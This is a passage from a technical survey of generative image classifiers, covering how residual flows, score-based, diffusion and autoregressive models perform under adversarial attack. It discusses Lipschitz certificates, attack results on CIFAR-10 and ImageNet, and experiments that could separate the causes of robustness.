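In one dimension with $J_g=0.5$, the first four terms give $0.5-0.125+0.042-0.016=0.401$, close to the exact value $\log1.5=0.405$. For a large network, one can estimate each trace without building the matrix by averaging $v^{\top}J_g^n v$ over random standard Gaussian vectors $v$.

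Behrmann and colleagues cut the series off after 5 to 10 terms, which leaves a small bias. *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling* (Chen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) found that a larger network learned to exploit this bias. Its estimated score fell below 0.8 bits per dimension while its true score stayed above 3.66. The paper instead uses a "Russian roulette" estimator, which always computes the first two terms, then adds more until a coin toss ends the sum. It divides each extra term by the probability of reaching it, which makes the estimate unbiased, and uses four terms on average. With this estimator and a better activation function, the flow reached 3.28 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.35 for Glow.

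### Accuracy and density in the hybrid models

Chen and colleagues trained hybrid models with the usual weighted sum of classification and likelihood terms. Their classifier uses features from three depths of the flow, not only the final latent vector. For comparison, they replaced the residual blocks with coupling blocks, which had no Lipschitz limit. They tried the coupling blocks both with and without Glow's learned channel mixing.

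Perugachi-Diaz, Tomczak and Bhulai (2021), in *Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish*, later changed the inside of the residual block. In their dense blocks, each layer of $g$ passes on its input alongside its output. They compared their model with the numbers that Chen and colleagues had published. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Block | Accuracy, $\lambda=0$ | Accuracy, $\lambda=1/D$ | Bits/dim, $\lambda=1/D$ | Accuracy, $\lambda=1$ | Bits/dim, $\lambda=1$ |
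|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 89.77% | 87.58% | 4.30 | 67.62% | 3.54 |
| Coupling with channel mixing | 90.82% | 87.96% | 4.09 | 67.38% | 3.47 |
| Residual | 91.78% | 90.47% | 3.62 | 70.32% | 3.39 |
| Dense | 92.40% | 90.79% | 3.49 | 75.67% | 3.31 |

The residual flow is better at both tasks at every weight. Its advantage is clearest at $\lambda=1/D$, where it makes about a fifth fewer errors than the better coupling flow and needs about 1,400 fewer bits to encode each image. Adding the likelihood term at this weight lowers the residual flow's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and that coupling flow's by 2.9. Chen and colleagues conclude that coupling blocks are less flexible and can do only one of the two tasks well at a time.

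The other datasets show the same pattern:

| Data and block | Accuracy, $\lambda=0$ | Accuracy, $\lambda=1/D$ | Bits/dim, $\lambda=1/D$ | Accuracy, $\lambda=1$ | Bits/dim, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, coupling with channel mixing | 99.56% | 98.93% | 1.15 | 94.22% | 1.03 |
| MNIST, residual | 99.53% | 99.46% | 1.01 | 98.69% | 0.99 |
| SVHN, coupling with channel mixing | 96.72% | 95.49% | 2.61 | 46.58% | 2.17 |
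| SVHN, residual | 96.72% | 95.79% | 2.29 | 58.52% | 2.06 |

The problem with plain likelihood training persists even with a better architecture. The residual flow misclassifies more than 40% of house numbers at $\lambda=1$, but only 4% at $\lambda=1/D$.

The Lipschitz limit probably doesn't explain the residual flow's better results. Residual blocks also differ from coupling blocks in that they update all their variables at once instead of only half. When Behrmann and colleagues removed the limit from an otherwise identical residual classifier, its CIFAR-10 error barely changed, from 6.78% to 6.69%.

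The Lipschitz bound can make density models worse. Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues enlarged a small Residual Flow from 8.7 to 19.1 million parameters by making $g$ wider and deeper, and its score worsened from 3.42 to 7.02 bits per dimension. They suspect that each bounded layer slightly shrinks the differences between inputs, until little signal remains. On random inputs with 1,024 dimensions, the standard activation function reduced distances to 51% of their original size on average, and their replacement to 71%. Preserving these differences helps the density model, but an attacker also relies on the network to preserve small differences.

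### What the bound certifies

Suppose every $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $k$. One block stretches a change in its input by a factor of at most $1+k$, and $L$ blocks in a row by at most $(1+k)^L$. If the latent vector of an image lies a distance $m$ from the nearest point with a different label, an attacker has to move the image by at least

$$r=\frac{m}{(1+k)^L}$$

This is a certificate. It holds for every possible attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, contrasts such guarantees with adversarial training, which offers none. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) gives a version based on class scores. If no score changes by more than $K$ times the size of the perturbation, a label with a lead of $M$ over the runner-up is safe up to a size of $M/(2K)$, since one score can fall while the other rises.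 (The paper prints the condition as $M>K\epsilon/2$, with the 2 on the wrong side.)

For a residual flow with $k=0.98$, $L=16$ and $m=10$, the product is about 55,800 and the certified radius is about 0.00018. This radius is roughly a twentieth of one brightness level in a single pixel and about 700 times smaller than the budget of 0.13 that Fetaya and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, so the certificate is valid but useless.

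The limit on $g$ exists to make the block invertible, but an invertible function can still be very sensitive to its input. For example, $f(x)=1{,}000{,}000\,x$ is invertible. A residual flow can also reach its Lipschitz bound exactly, since with $g(x)=0.98x$ in all 16 blocks, the network multiplies every input by 55,800. This uniform stretching also gives the largest log-determinant that the limit allows, so the likelihood term pushes the network toward it until the Gaussian penalty on large latent vectors balances this pressure.

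The bound for the published models is far weaker than in this example. Chen and colleagues limit the Lipschitz constant of each weight matrix to 0.98. With three matrices per block, $k$ is at most 0.94, but the CIFAR-10 model has 48 blocks, so the bound for the whole flow is $1.94^{48}$, or about $7\times10^{13}$.

Even that number excludes parts of the network that have no fixed limit. Normalization layers before and after each block rescale every channel by a learned factor, and the classifier's branches are unconstrained. On MNIST, the model first applies a logit transform to the pixels, which magnifies changes near pure black by a factor of up to 100,000. With the usual noise added, a typical black pixel lies slightly above zero, where the factor is still about 500.

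Lowering the limit $c$ makes the bound much tighter. The next table uses the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Behrmann and colleagues, which have 54 blocks and no likelihood term. The worst-case stretch is calculated from $c$ and excludes the normalization layers.

| Limit per convolution, $c$ | Limit per block, $k=c^3$ | Worst-case stretch | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | 6.69% |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | $7\times10^{12}$ | 6.78% |
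| 0.8 | 0.51 | $5\times10^{9}$ | 6.86% |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | $8\times10^{6}$ | 6.93% |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 39,000 | 7.72% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 580 | 8.71% |

Going from 0.9 to 0.5 divides the worst case by about 12 billion and lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. The certified radius wouldn't grow by the same factor, because a network that stretches less probably also leaves the classes closer together, which reduces $m$. Still, a useful certificate for a pure classifier looks less hopeless than the first example suggests. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) explains that most networks designed for certification go further and hold every layer to a factor of 1, so the product stays at 1 however deep the network is.

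A flow that models pixels well cannot have a small Lipschitz constant. The determinant is the product of the stretch factors in all directions, so the largest factor is at least their geometric mean. The hybrid residual flow at $\lambda=1/D$ scores 3.62 bits per dimension. By the calculation used earlier for Glow, its log-determinant must contribute about 6.4 bits per dimension, so the geometric mean stretch from pixels to latent vector is about 86. No valid Lipschitz constant for this map can be much smaller than 86. For $m=10$, even a perfectly tight bound would certify a radius of at most 0.12.

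This ceiling limits only the certificate. The classifier itself may be more robust, because the flow may stretch space less than average in the direction that leads to another class. The ceiling still means that better density scores require a larger Lipschitz constant. *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows* (2021) studies this conflict in general and derives limits on how well a flow with a given Lipschitz constant can fit a distribution.

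### The bound compared with an actual attack

No one appears to have published an attack on the predicted label of a residual flow trained with both the likelihood and classification terms. The nearest evidence comes from Bai and colleagues, who attacked an invertible residual network trained only to classify. A Carlini-Wagner attack with an average $L_2$ change of 0.085 reduced its accuracy to under 8%.

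In the same experiment, the network greatly magnified some changes to its input and almost erased others. The Carlini-Wagner attack moved the features after the last residual block by 1.90 on average, about 22 times as far as it moved the pixels. For projected gradient descent, the factor was about 16. In the attack that starts from the features and runs the network backwards, the pixels moved about 160 times as far as the features.

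If the 64 in the model's name counts its layers, the model has about 21 blocks, and with $c=0.9$ the bound allows a worst-case stretch close to 100,000. Taking the attack's 1.90 as a rough value for $m$, the certified radius is about 0.00002, some 4,000 times smaller than the change the attack needed. The smallest change that fools the classifier lies somewhere between that radius and the attack's change. The attack shows that this network is easy to fool, which a small certified radius alone would not establish.

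Bai and colleagues also trained versions with tighter Lipschitz limits. For the fully invertible network they attacked, lowering the limit from 0.9 to 0.5 reduced clean accuracy from 90.00% to 83.31%, and lowering it to 0.1 reduced it to 65.72%. They report attacks only on the model with the 0.9 limit. Running the same attacks on the others would show whether a tighter limit makes these classifiers harder to fool in practice.

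### Where the bound does help

The Lipschitz bound helps the likelihood more clearly than the label, because it also controls the inverse. If the residual branch of a block has Lipschitz bound $k < 1$, the block's inverse magnifies errors by at most $1/(1-k)$. An affine coupling layer has no such global guarantee, since it can multiply some variables by a factor close to zero.

In their study of exploding inverses, Behrmann and colleagues illustrate the danger with layers that multiply a variable by 0.1 and then add 0.123456789. Ten such layers shrink the difference between two inputs by a factor of ten billion. Single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, so rounding destroys the difference. The inverse exists mathematically, but computing it magnifies the rounding error by the same factor, so it cannot recover the original inputs.

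The group's CIFAR-10 Glow, which could not reconstruct uniform noise or many texture images, also had infinite reconstruction errors on two other kinds of noise, on 39% of Tiny ImageNet images and on 25% of photographs of places. A Residual Flow trained on CIFAR-10 never had an infinite error. Glow was far more precise on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and its average error on CIFAR-10 was 0.00006, compared with 0.03 for the Residual Flow. But on the texture, Tiny ImageNet and places images that Glow could reconstruct, its average error was three to five times the Residual Flow's.

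For a classifier that rejects unlikely inputs, a residual flow's Lipschitz bound ensures that the likelihood formula still applies to strange images, but not that those images get a low likelihood. Coupling layers that only shift their input also have Lipschitz bounds in both directions if the network that computes the shift has a bounded Lipschitz constant, so this property doesn't require residual blocks.

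The bound also limits attacks on the likelihood, but again only weakly. If a flow stretches changes by at most $K$, a perturbation of length $\delta$ can lower the Gaussian part of the log-likelihood by at most

$$K\delta\lVert z\rVert+\tfrac12K^2\delta^2$$

Xia and colleagues use this inequality for the main part of a flow, though their printed version omits the $K^2$. With $K=55{,}800$ and $\delta=0.13$, the second term alone allows a drop of 26 million nats. Xia and colleagues also warn that limiting the main part does not protect the layers that split off variables between stages. The CIFAR-10 Residual Flow has no such layers, but the versions for larger images do.

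Newer designs control the whole network's Lipschitz constant more directly. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024), motivated in part by the work on exploding inverses, fits a step function with networks certified to stretch or shrink distances by at most a factor of 10. It proposes these networks for learning surrogate loss functions, not for resisting attacks.

Training can also reduce the stretching, but without any guarantee. Behrmann and colleagues trained coupling-based CIFAR-10 classifiers in three ways: on labels alone, with a small likelihood term, and with a penalty on how much the network and its inverse stretch small random changes. They measured the Jacobian's largest stretch factor, which matters most to an attacker, and its condition number, the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest.

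| Coupling layers and training | Accuracy | Largest stretch | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift only, labels alone | 89.73% | 4,400 | 72,000 |
| Shift only, likelihood term | 89.52% | 66 | 1,700 |
| Shift only, stretch penalty | 89.71% | 26 | 300 |
| Affine, labels alone | 89.07% | 1,700 | $8.6\times10^{14}$ |
| Affine, likelihood term | 89.71% | 77 | 2,200 |
| Affine, stretch penalty | 89.47% | 15 | 160 |

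The likelihood term reduced the largest stretch by a factor of 67 in one architecture and 22 in the other, with almost no change in accuracy. Its Gaussian part penalizes large latent vectors, which holds down the largest stretch factors. The likelihood also rewards a large determinant, but this mainly raises the smallest factors, so it need not make the flow more sensitive. This reduction is the best evidence so far for a mechanism by which a small generative weight could make a classifier harder to fool. However, the group did not attack the labels, and the classifier on top of the flow could magnify the features again. The stretch penalty worked even better and needs no density model.

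## Whether a stronger density model would be more robust

The flow classifiers that failed under attack were mediocre density models, so their failure may be due to weak models rather than the generative approach itself. Fetaya and colleagues' hand-built shell example shows that near-perfect likelihood does not guarantee robustness, but a better model of real photographs might still be harder to fool in practice. Since 2021, researchers have built classifiers on much stronger models.

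*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* makes a theoretical case that a stronger density model would be more robust. It derives the best possible diffusion model for a finite set of images, turns it into a classifier and runs AutoAttack on it. The classifier keeps 100% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. The paper takes this as confirmation that accurate density estimation makes classification robust.

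This ideal model minimizes its loss on the test images as well as the training images, so in effect it has stored every test image with its label. It classifies by a weighted distance to the stored images. An attack of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image at most 1.74 from its stored original, which remains the closest match unless an image of another class lies within about 3.5 of that original. The experiment shows that memorizing the test labels protects a classifier, but it gives little evidence about the robustness of a model that has to generalize to new images.

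### A continuous flow with near-perfect accuracy

Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, ran the first direct test. A score-based model learns the score $s$, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, at every noise level. The score defines an ordinary differential equation that carries an image to a nearly Gaussian latent vector:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\tilde f(x,t,y)=f(x,t)-\tfrac12\,g(t)^2\,s(x,t,y)$$

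The functions $f$ and $g$ are fixed and describe how noise enters the image, and $y$ is the class label. Over a tiny time step $dt$, the equation maps $x$ to $x+\tilde f\,dt$. The log-determinant of that step is $dt$ times the trace of the Jacobian of $\tilde f$, which is the divergence $\nabla\cdot\tilde f$. Adding up the steps gives

$$\log p(x(0)\mid y)=\log p_T(x(T))+\int_0^T\nabla\cdot\tilde f\,dt$$

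This is the change-of-variables formula with infinitely many layers, so the model acts as a continuous normalizing flow. The label enters the transformation, unlike in the Glow classifiers, so the determinant term differs between classes and no longer cancels in Bayes' rule. To classify an image, the model solves the equation once for each label.

On CIFAR-10 the classifier reached 95.04% accuracy at 3.11 bits per dimension, compared with 95.42% accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet. Fetaya and colleagues' best Glow reached 84.0% at 3.53, almost 1,300 bits per image worse, even though its training gave the label far more weight. (The paper also lists 67.3% for Mackowiak and colleagues' flow as a CIFAR-10 result, but that figure comes from ImageNet.) Evidently, a model trained for likelihood can still classify well. But the density score doesn't explain the accuracy, because the PixelCNN++ that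 Fetaya and colleagues trained on likelihood alone had a slightly better score of 3.05 and labelled only 25.5% of images correctly.

Projected gradient descent then reduced the accuracy to 0% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. The group used only 216 images because one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes, but since all 216 were misclassified, the true accuracy under attack is very probably below 1.4%. They also checked their gradients against numerical estimates. The $L_2$ budget is much larger than the one in the Glow experiments, so the results can't establish which kind of model is more robust. They do show that a model can have a strong density and excellent clean accuracy but no robustness at standard budgets.

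Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the blending test, in which Glow had given blends of two CIFAR-10 photographs a slightly higher likelihood than the photographs themselves. Across 500 pairs, the score-based model gave the blends a lower likelihood, as one would want. Its classifications were still easy to attack, so the lack of a low-likelihood region between classes can't have been the main reason that classifiers of natural images fail. Such a region might help a rejection rule, especially against a boundary attack that starts from an image of another class, but the experiments did not include a rejection rule.

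The classifier averaged 76.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions, compared with 74.42% for the WideResNet. Its advantage was confined to noise, which the model had learned to remove. Without the noise corruptions, the classifier averaged 75.71% and the WideResNet 80.21%.

### Classifying with one gradient

TarFlow, the transformer-based flow from Apple, processes an image as a sequence of patches. Each block transforms patch $x_d$ using only the patches before it:

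$$z_d=\frac{x_d-\mu(x_{<d})}{\sigma(x_{<d})}$$

The Jacobian is triangular, so the log-determinant is minus the sum of the $\log\sigma$ terms. The next block uses a different order. A class-conditional TarFlow also receives a learned vector for the class, its embedding. Exact classification on ImageNet would take a thousand forward passes, one per embedding. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Flowing Backwards*, replace them with one forward and one backward pass:

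1. Start with $K$ logits equal to zero, so that the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a weight of $1/K$.
2. Average the class embeddings $E_k$ with these weights to get $\bar e$.
3. Compute $\log p(x\mid\bar e)$.
4. Differentiate it with respect to the logits and predict the class with the largest derivative.

Working out the derivative of the softmax at equal weights shows what the last step measures:

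$$g_k=\frac1K\,\nabla_e\log p(x\mid e)\Big|_{e=\bar e}^{\top}(E_k-\bar e)$$

Apart from the factor $1/K$, this is the first-order estimate of how much the log-likelihood would change if the embedding of class $k$ replaced the average embedding. For equally common classes, the estimate ranks them exactly as Bayes' rule does if the log-likelihood is linear in the embedding, but it can rank them wrongly if not. Suppose three classes have one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1 and 5, with average 2, and an image has log-likelihood $-(e-1)^2$ under embedding $e$. The class at 1 has the highest likelihood. But the slope at 2 is −2, so the estimated changes are 4, 2 and −6, and the algorithm picks the class at 0.

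The average embedding also does not correspond to any actual class, and the density it produces is not the average of the class densities. With a true mixture of the class densities, the same gradient would equal $p(k\mid x)-1/K$ exactly, but computing that mixture requires all the passes the method is meant to avoid. The paper compares the method with linear classifiers trained on the flow's features and finds that taking more than one gradient step hardly changes the predictions.

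On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, a plain TarFlow classifies 39.97% of images correctly. Training its features to match those of DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained without labels, raises this to 57.02%. At 256 by 256 pixels, where the flow models the compressed output of an autoencoder, the same change raises accuracy from 40.22% to 56.24%. The gain depends heavily on the encoder. In a shorter training run at the lower resolution, DINOv2 raised accuracy from 37.43% to 57.35%, whereas two other encoders, CLIP and MAE, raised it only to 38.99% and 37.57%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from what DINOv2 has learned about objects.

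*Flowing Backwards* reports no adversarial attacks, and the 2026 work on transformer flows mostly has other goals. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) improves image generation. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains one TarFlow per class and applies Bayes' rule exactly, but it uses the flows to produce synthetic images with known label probabilities. Its calculated accuracy of 99.77% for cats, dogs and wild animals is the best possible on those synthetic images, not a score on photographs. No one appears to have published an attack on the labels a transformer flow assigns.

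Such an attack should not target only the one-gradient rule, because it might exploit just the linear approximation. An evaluator would have to check whether the attacked images also fool the exact rule.

### Diffusion classifiers under attack

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* tested a diffusion classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 images, both alone and after a cleaning step. The classifier compares average denoising errors across classes. The cleaning step changes each pixel by up to 8/255 to raise the image's likelihood without using a label. The table compares both versions with the score-based classifier and with an ordinary network adversarially trained on $L_\infty$ attacks.

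| Classifier | Clean | $L_\infty$ budget 8/255 | $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based, exact likelihood | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Cleaning, then diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Cleaning, then ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |

The diffusion classifier without cleaning is the most informative case because AutoAttack can follow its gradients directly. It keeps 77% accuracy at an $L_2$ budget where the score-based classifier keeps none. Random gradients are unlikely to explain this result, since gradients recomputed with fresh noise had a cosine similarity of about 98%.

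Most of the $L_\infty$ figure of 75.67% depends on the cleaning step. Cleaning followed by an ordinary classifier reaches 71.68%, so the generative classifier adds only about four points. The exact gradient through five cleaning steps needed too much memory, so the attack approximated it by treating the cleaning as if it left the image unchanged. With a single cleaning step, the exact gradient was feasible and gave 69.53%, close to the 69.92% from the approximation. This supports the approximation but doesn't show that it holds for five steps.

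An attack that slightly distorts the shapes in an image left the diffusion classifier's accuracy at 93.55%, exactly its clean accuracy, but reduced the accuracy of networks adversarially trained on $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ attacks to between 3% and 5%. This result also looks too good, because an attack that never succeeds may be poorly suited to the model. Testing a different attack of the same kind would be a useful check.

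No stronger published attack seems to break the diffusion classifier itself. Related defences that use diffusion only to clean images have fared badly. The same paper cut the measured $L_\infty$ accuracy of one of them, DiffPure, from 71.29% to 44.53% by using exact gradients and a larger step size. When *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) used the same random noise in the attack and the test, the image-cleaning defences kept only 23.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29.5% on ImageNet. The cleaning step uses both randomness and optimization at test time. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on either because, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), adaptive attacks often break them.

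### What the certificates cover

All the numbers in the table are empirical, so a better attack could lower them, unlike a certified distance. Chen and colleagues used a smoothness guarantee to certify an average distance of 0.156 for the plain diffusion classifier. This result is therefore the firmest evidence that a generative classifier can be more robust than the Glow classifiers, which attacks nearly always fooled at 0.13. But the average doesn't show how many images have a certified distance above 0.13.

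The version with randomized smoothing gives the larger certificates. It takes a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and 1,000 of each ImageNet image. Besides the results at 0.25 and 0.5 given earlier, it certifies 54.5% of CIFAR-10 images at an $L_2$ radius of 0.75 and 38.2% at 1.0. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, it certifies 46.3% at 0.25 and 38.3% at 0.5, with 54.4% clean accuracy. These certificates do not cover the attacks in the table's $L_\infty$ column, because that budget allows larger $L_2$ changes.

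Voting over noisy copies would make any classifier more stable, so the diffusion classifier should be compared with other classifiers that vote. At a distance of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network trained on noisy images reaches 61.0% certified accuracy. An ordinary classifier reaches 76.6% when a diffusion model first removes the noise, with the help of extra training data. The diffusion classifier reaches 82.2%. Noise and denoising account for much of this result, but using a generative classifier seems to improve certified accuracy further.

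With 10,000 copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, one CIFAR-10 image requires about 100 million network evaluations by the paper's formula, although the paper gives the figure as a billion.

### Autoregressive classifiers and natural shifts

Autoregressive models convert an image into a sequence of discrete tokens and predict each token from those before it. One pass gives the likelihood of the tokens for one class. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) used a model that predicts tokens from coarse to fine. They found that adding almost invisible noise to the image's features changed 69% of the tokens. Averaging the likelihood over ten noisy versions raised accuracy from 83.30% to 88.26% on 100 ImageNet classes.

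The paper reports tests of the classifier on natural distribution shifts, not adversarial attacks. On artistic renderings of the ImageNet classes, the final version was 33.1% accurate, compared with 44.0% for a ResNet-50. On sketches, the figures were 34.0% and 45.5%. It did better on ImageNet-A, with 10.0% against 6.8% for the best ResNet. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong. The paper calls this an adversarial shift, but no attacker optimized the photographs against this model.

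The comparison also includes Mackowiak and colleagues' most generative flow, which did far worse than the ResNets on every shift except ImageNet-A. But the setup may have put the flow at a disadvantage. Its accuracy on ordinary images was only 51.12% with a hundred classes, compared with the 67.3% that Mackowiak and colleagues measured with all thousand, and having fewer classes should make the task easier.

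*Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion with a model that can read the tokens in any order. Averaging the log-likelihood over 20 random orders gave the largest model 81.3% accuracy on ImageNet and 53.0% on artistic renderings, compared with 82.7% and 48.6% for a linear classifier on DINOv2 features. Again, all the tests concern natural shifts.

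Converting an image to discrete tokens blocks the gradient, so a failed gradient attack on either model would be weak evidence of robustness unless a gradient-free attack also failed. The tokens are sensitive to faint noise, which suggests that an attacker could find many small changes to exploit.

### Density quality, many evaluations or noise

Density quality is a poor explanation for the diffusion classifier's better results. The score-based classifier has a good density but no measured robustness. Better estimates of the likelihood don't even reliably improve clean accuracy. When Sudakov and colleagues estimated the likelihood more tightly, by averaging the probabilities over orders before taking the logarithm, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 76.0%. They also note that diffusion classifiers do better with the simple training loss than with a proper bound on the likelihood.

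As Chen, Inouye and Gao increased the size of their autoregressive model, the generated images improved but accuracy fell from 83.30% to 64.96%. The larger models could predict an image's details from its other parts even when given the wrong class, so the likelihood rose for right and wrong classes alike, and the label again accounted for only a small share of it.

The diffusion classifier differs from the score-based classifier by averaging over noise when it labels an image, which is also the basis of its smoothness guarantee. Both models learn by denoising and use many network evaluations per image, which the score-based classifier needs to solve its differential equation, so these shared features are not enough for robustness.

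An ablation in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* fits this explanation. Using fewer noise levels hardly changed clean accuracy but significantly lowered robust accuracy. The paper attributes the drop to a weaker link between the score and the likelihood, and the experiment, which used 100 images, can't show which explanation is right. Sudakov and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on natural shifts. With the same network, averaging over 20 orders instead of using one raised accuracy on artistic renderings from 35.1% to 46.9%. Averaging can therefore help without a better density model, though they averaged over orders rather than noise levels, and the images were not attacked.

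Zimmermann and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that a robust generative classifier may need a latent space with few dimensions. The diffusion classifier is evidence against this because it adds noise to the full-size CIFAR-10 image.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most direct experiment would use one trained diffusion model to classify the same images in two ways, by the exact likelihood from the differential equation and by the average denoising error. Because the density model would be the same, any difference in robustness would come from the scoring. The published comparison between 0% and 77% uses two different networks.

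The reverse experiment would add noise averaging to a flow. TarFlow would suit this because it trains on slightly noisy images, which *The Coupling Within* (2026) says greatly improves its generalization. An evaluator could average $\log p(x+\varepsilon\mid y)$ over a fixed set of noise draws for each class, then vary the number of draws. Fixing the draws would keep the averaging but remove the randomness that can mislead a gradient attack. An ordinary classifier trained on the same noise and averaged over the same draws would show how much of the benefit requires a density model.

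One could isolate the effect of density quality by attacking TarFlows of several sizes that use the same scoring rule and plotting robust accuracy against bits per dimension. Khorasani and colleagues' synthetic images allow a stricter test, because the flows' densities are exactly right for those images by construction. If tiny changes to the images still flipped the label given by Bayes' rule, a poor fit to the data could not be the reason. The result might not carry over to photographs, but it would test the claim that a perfect density model is enough for robustness.
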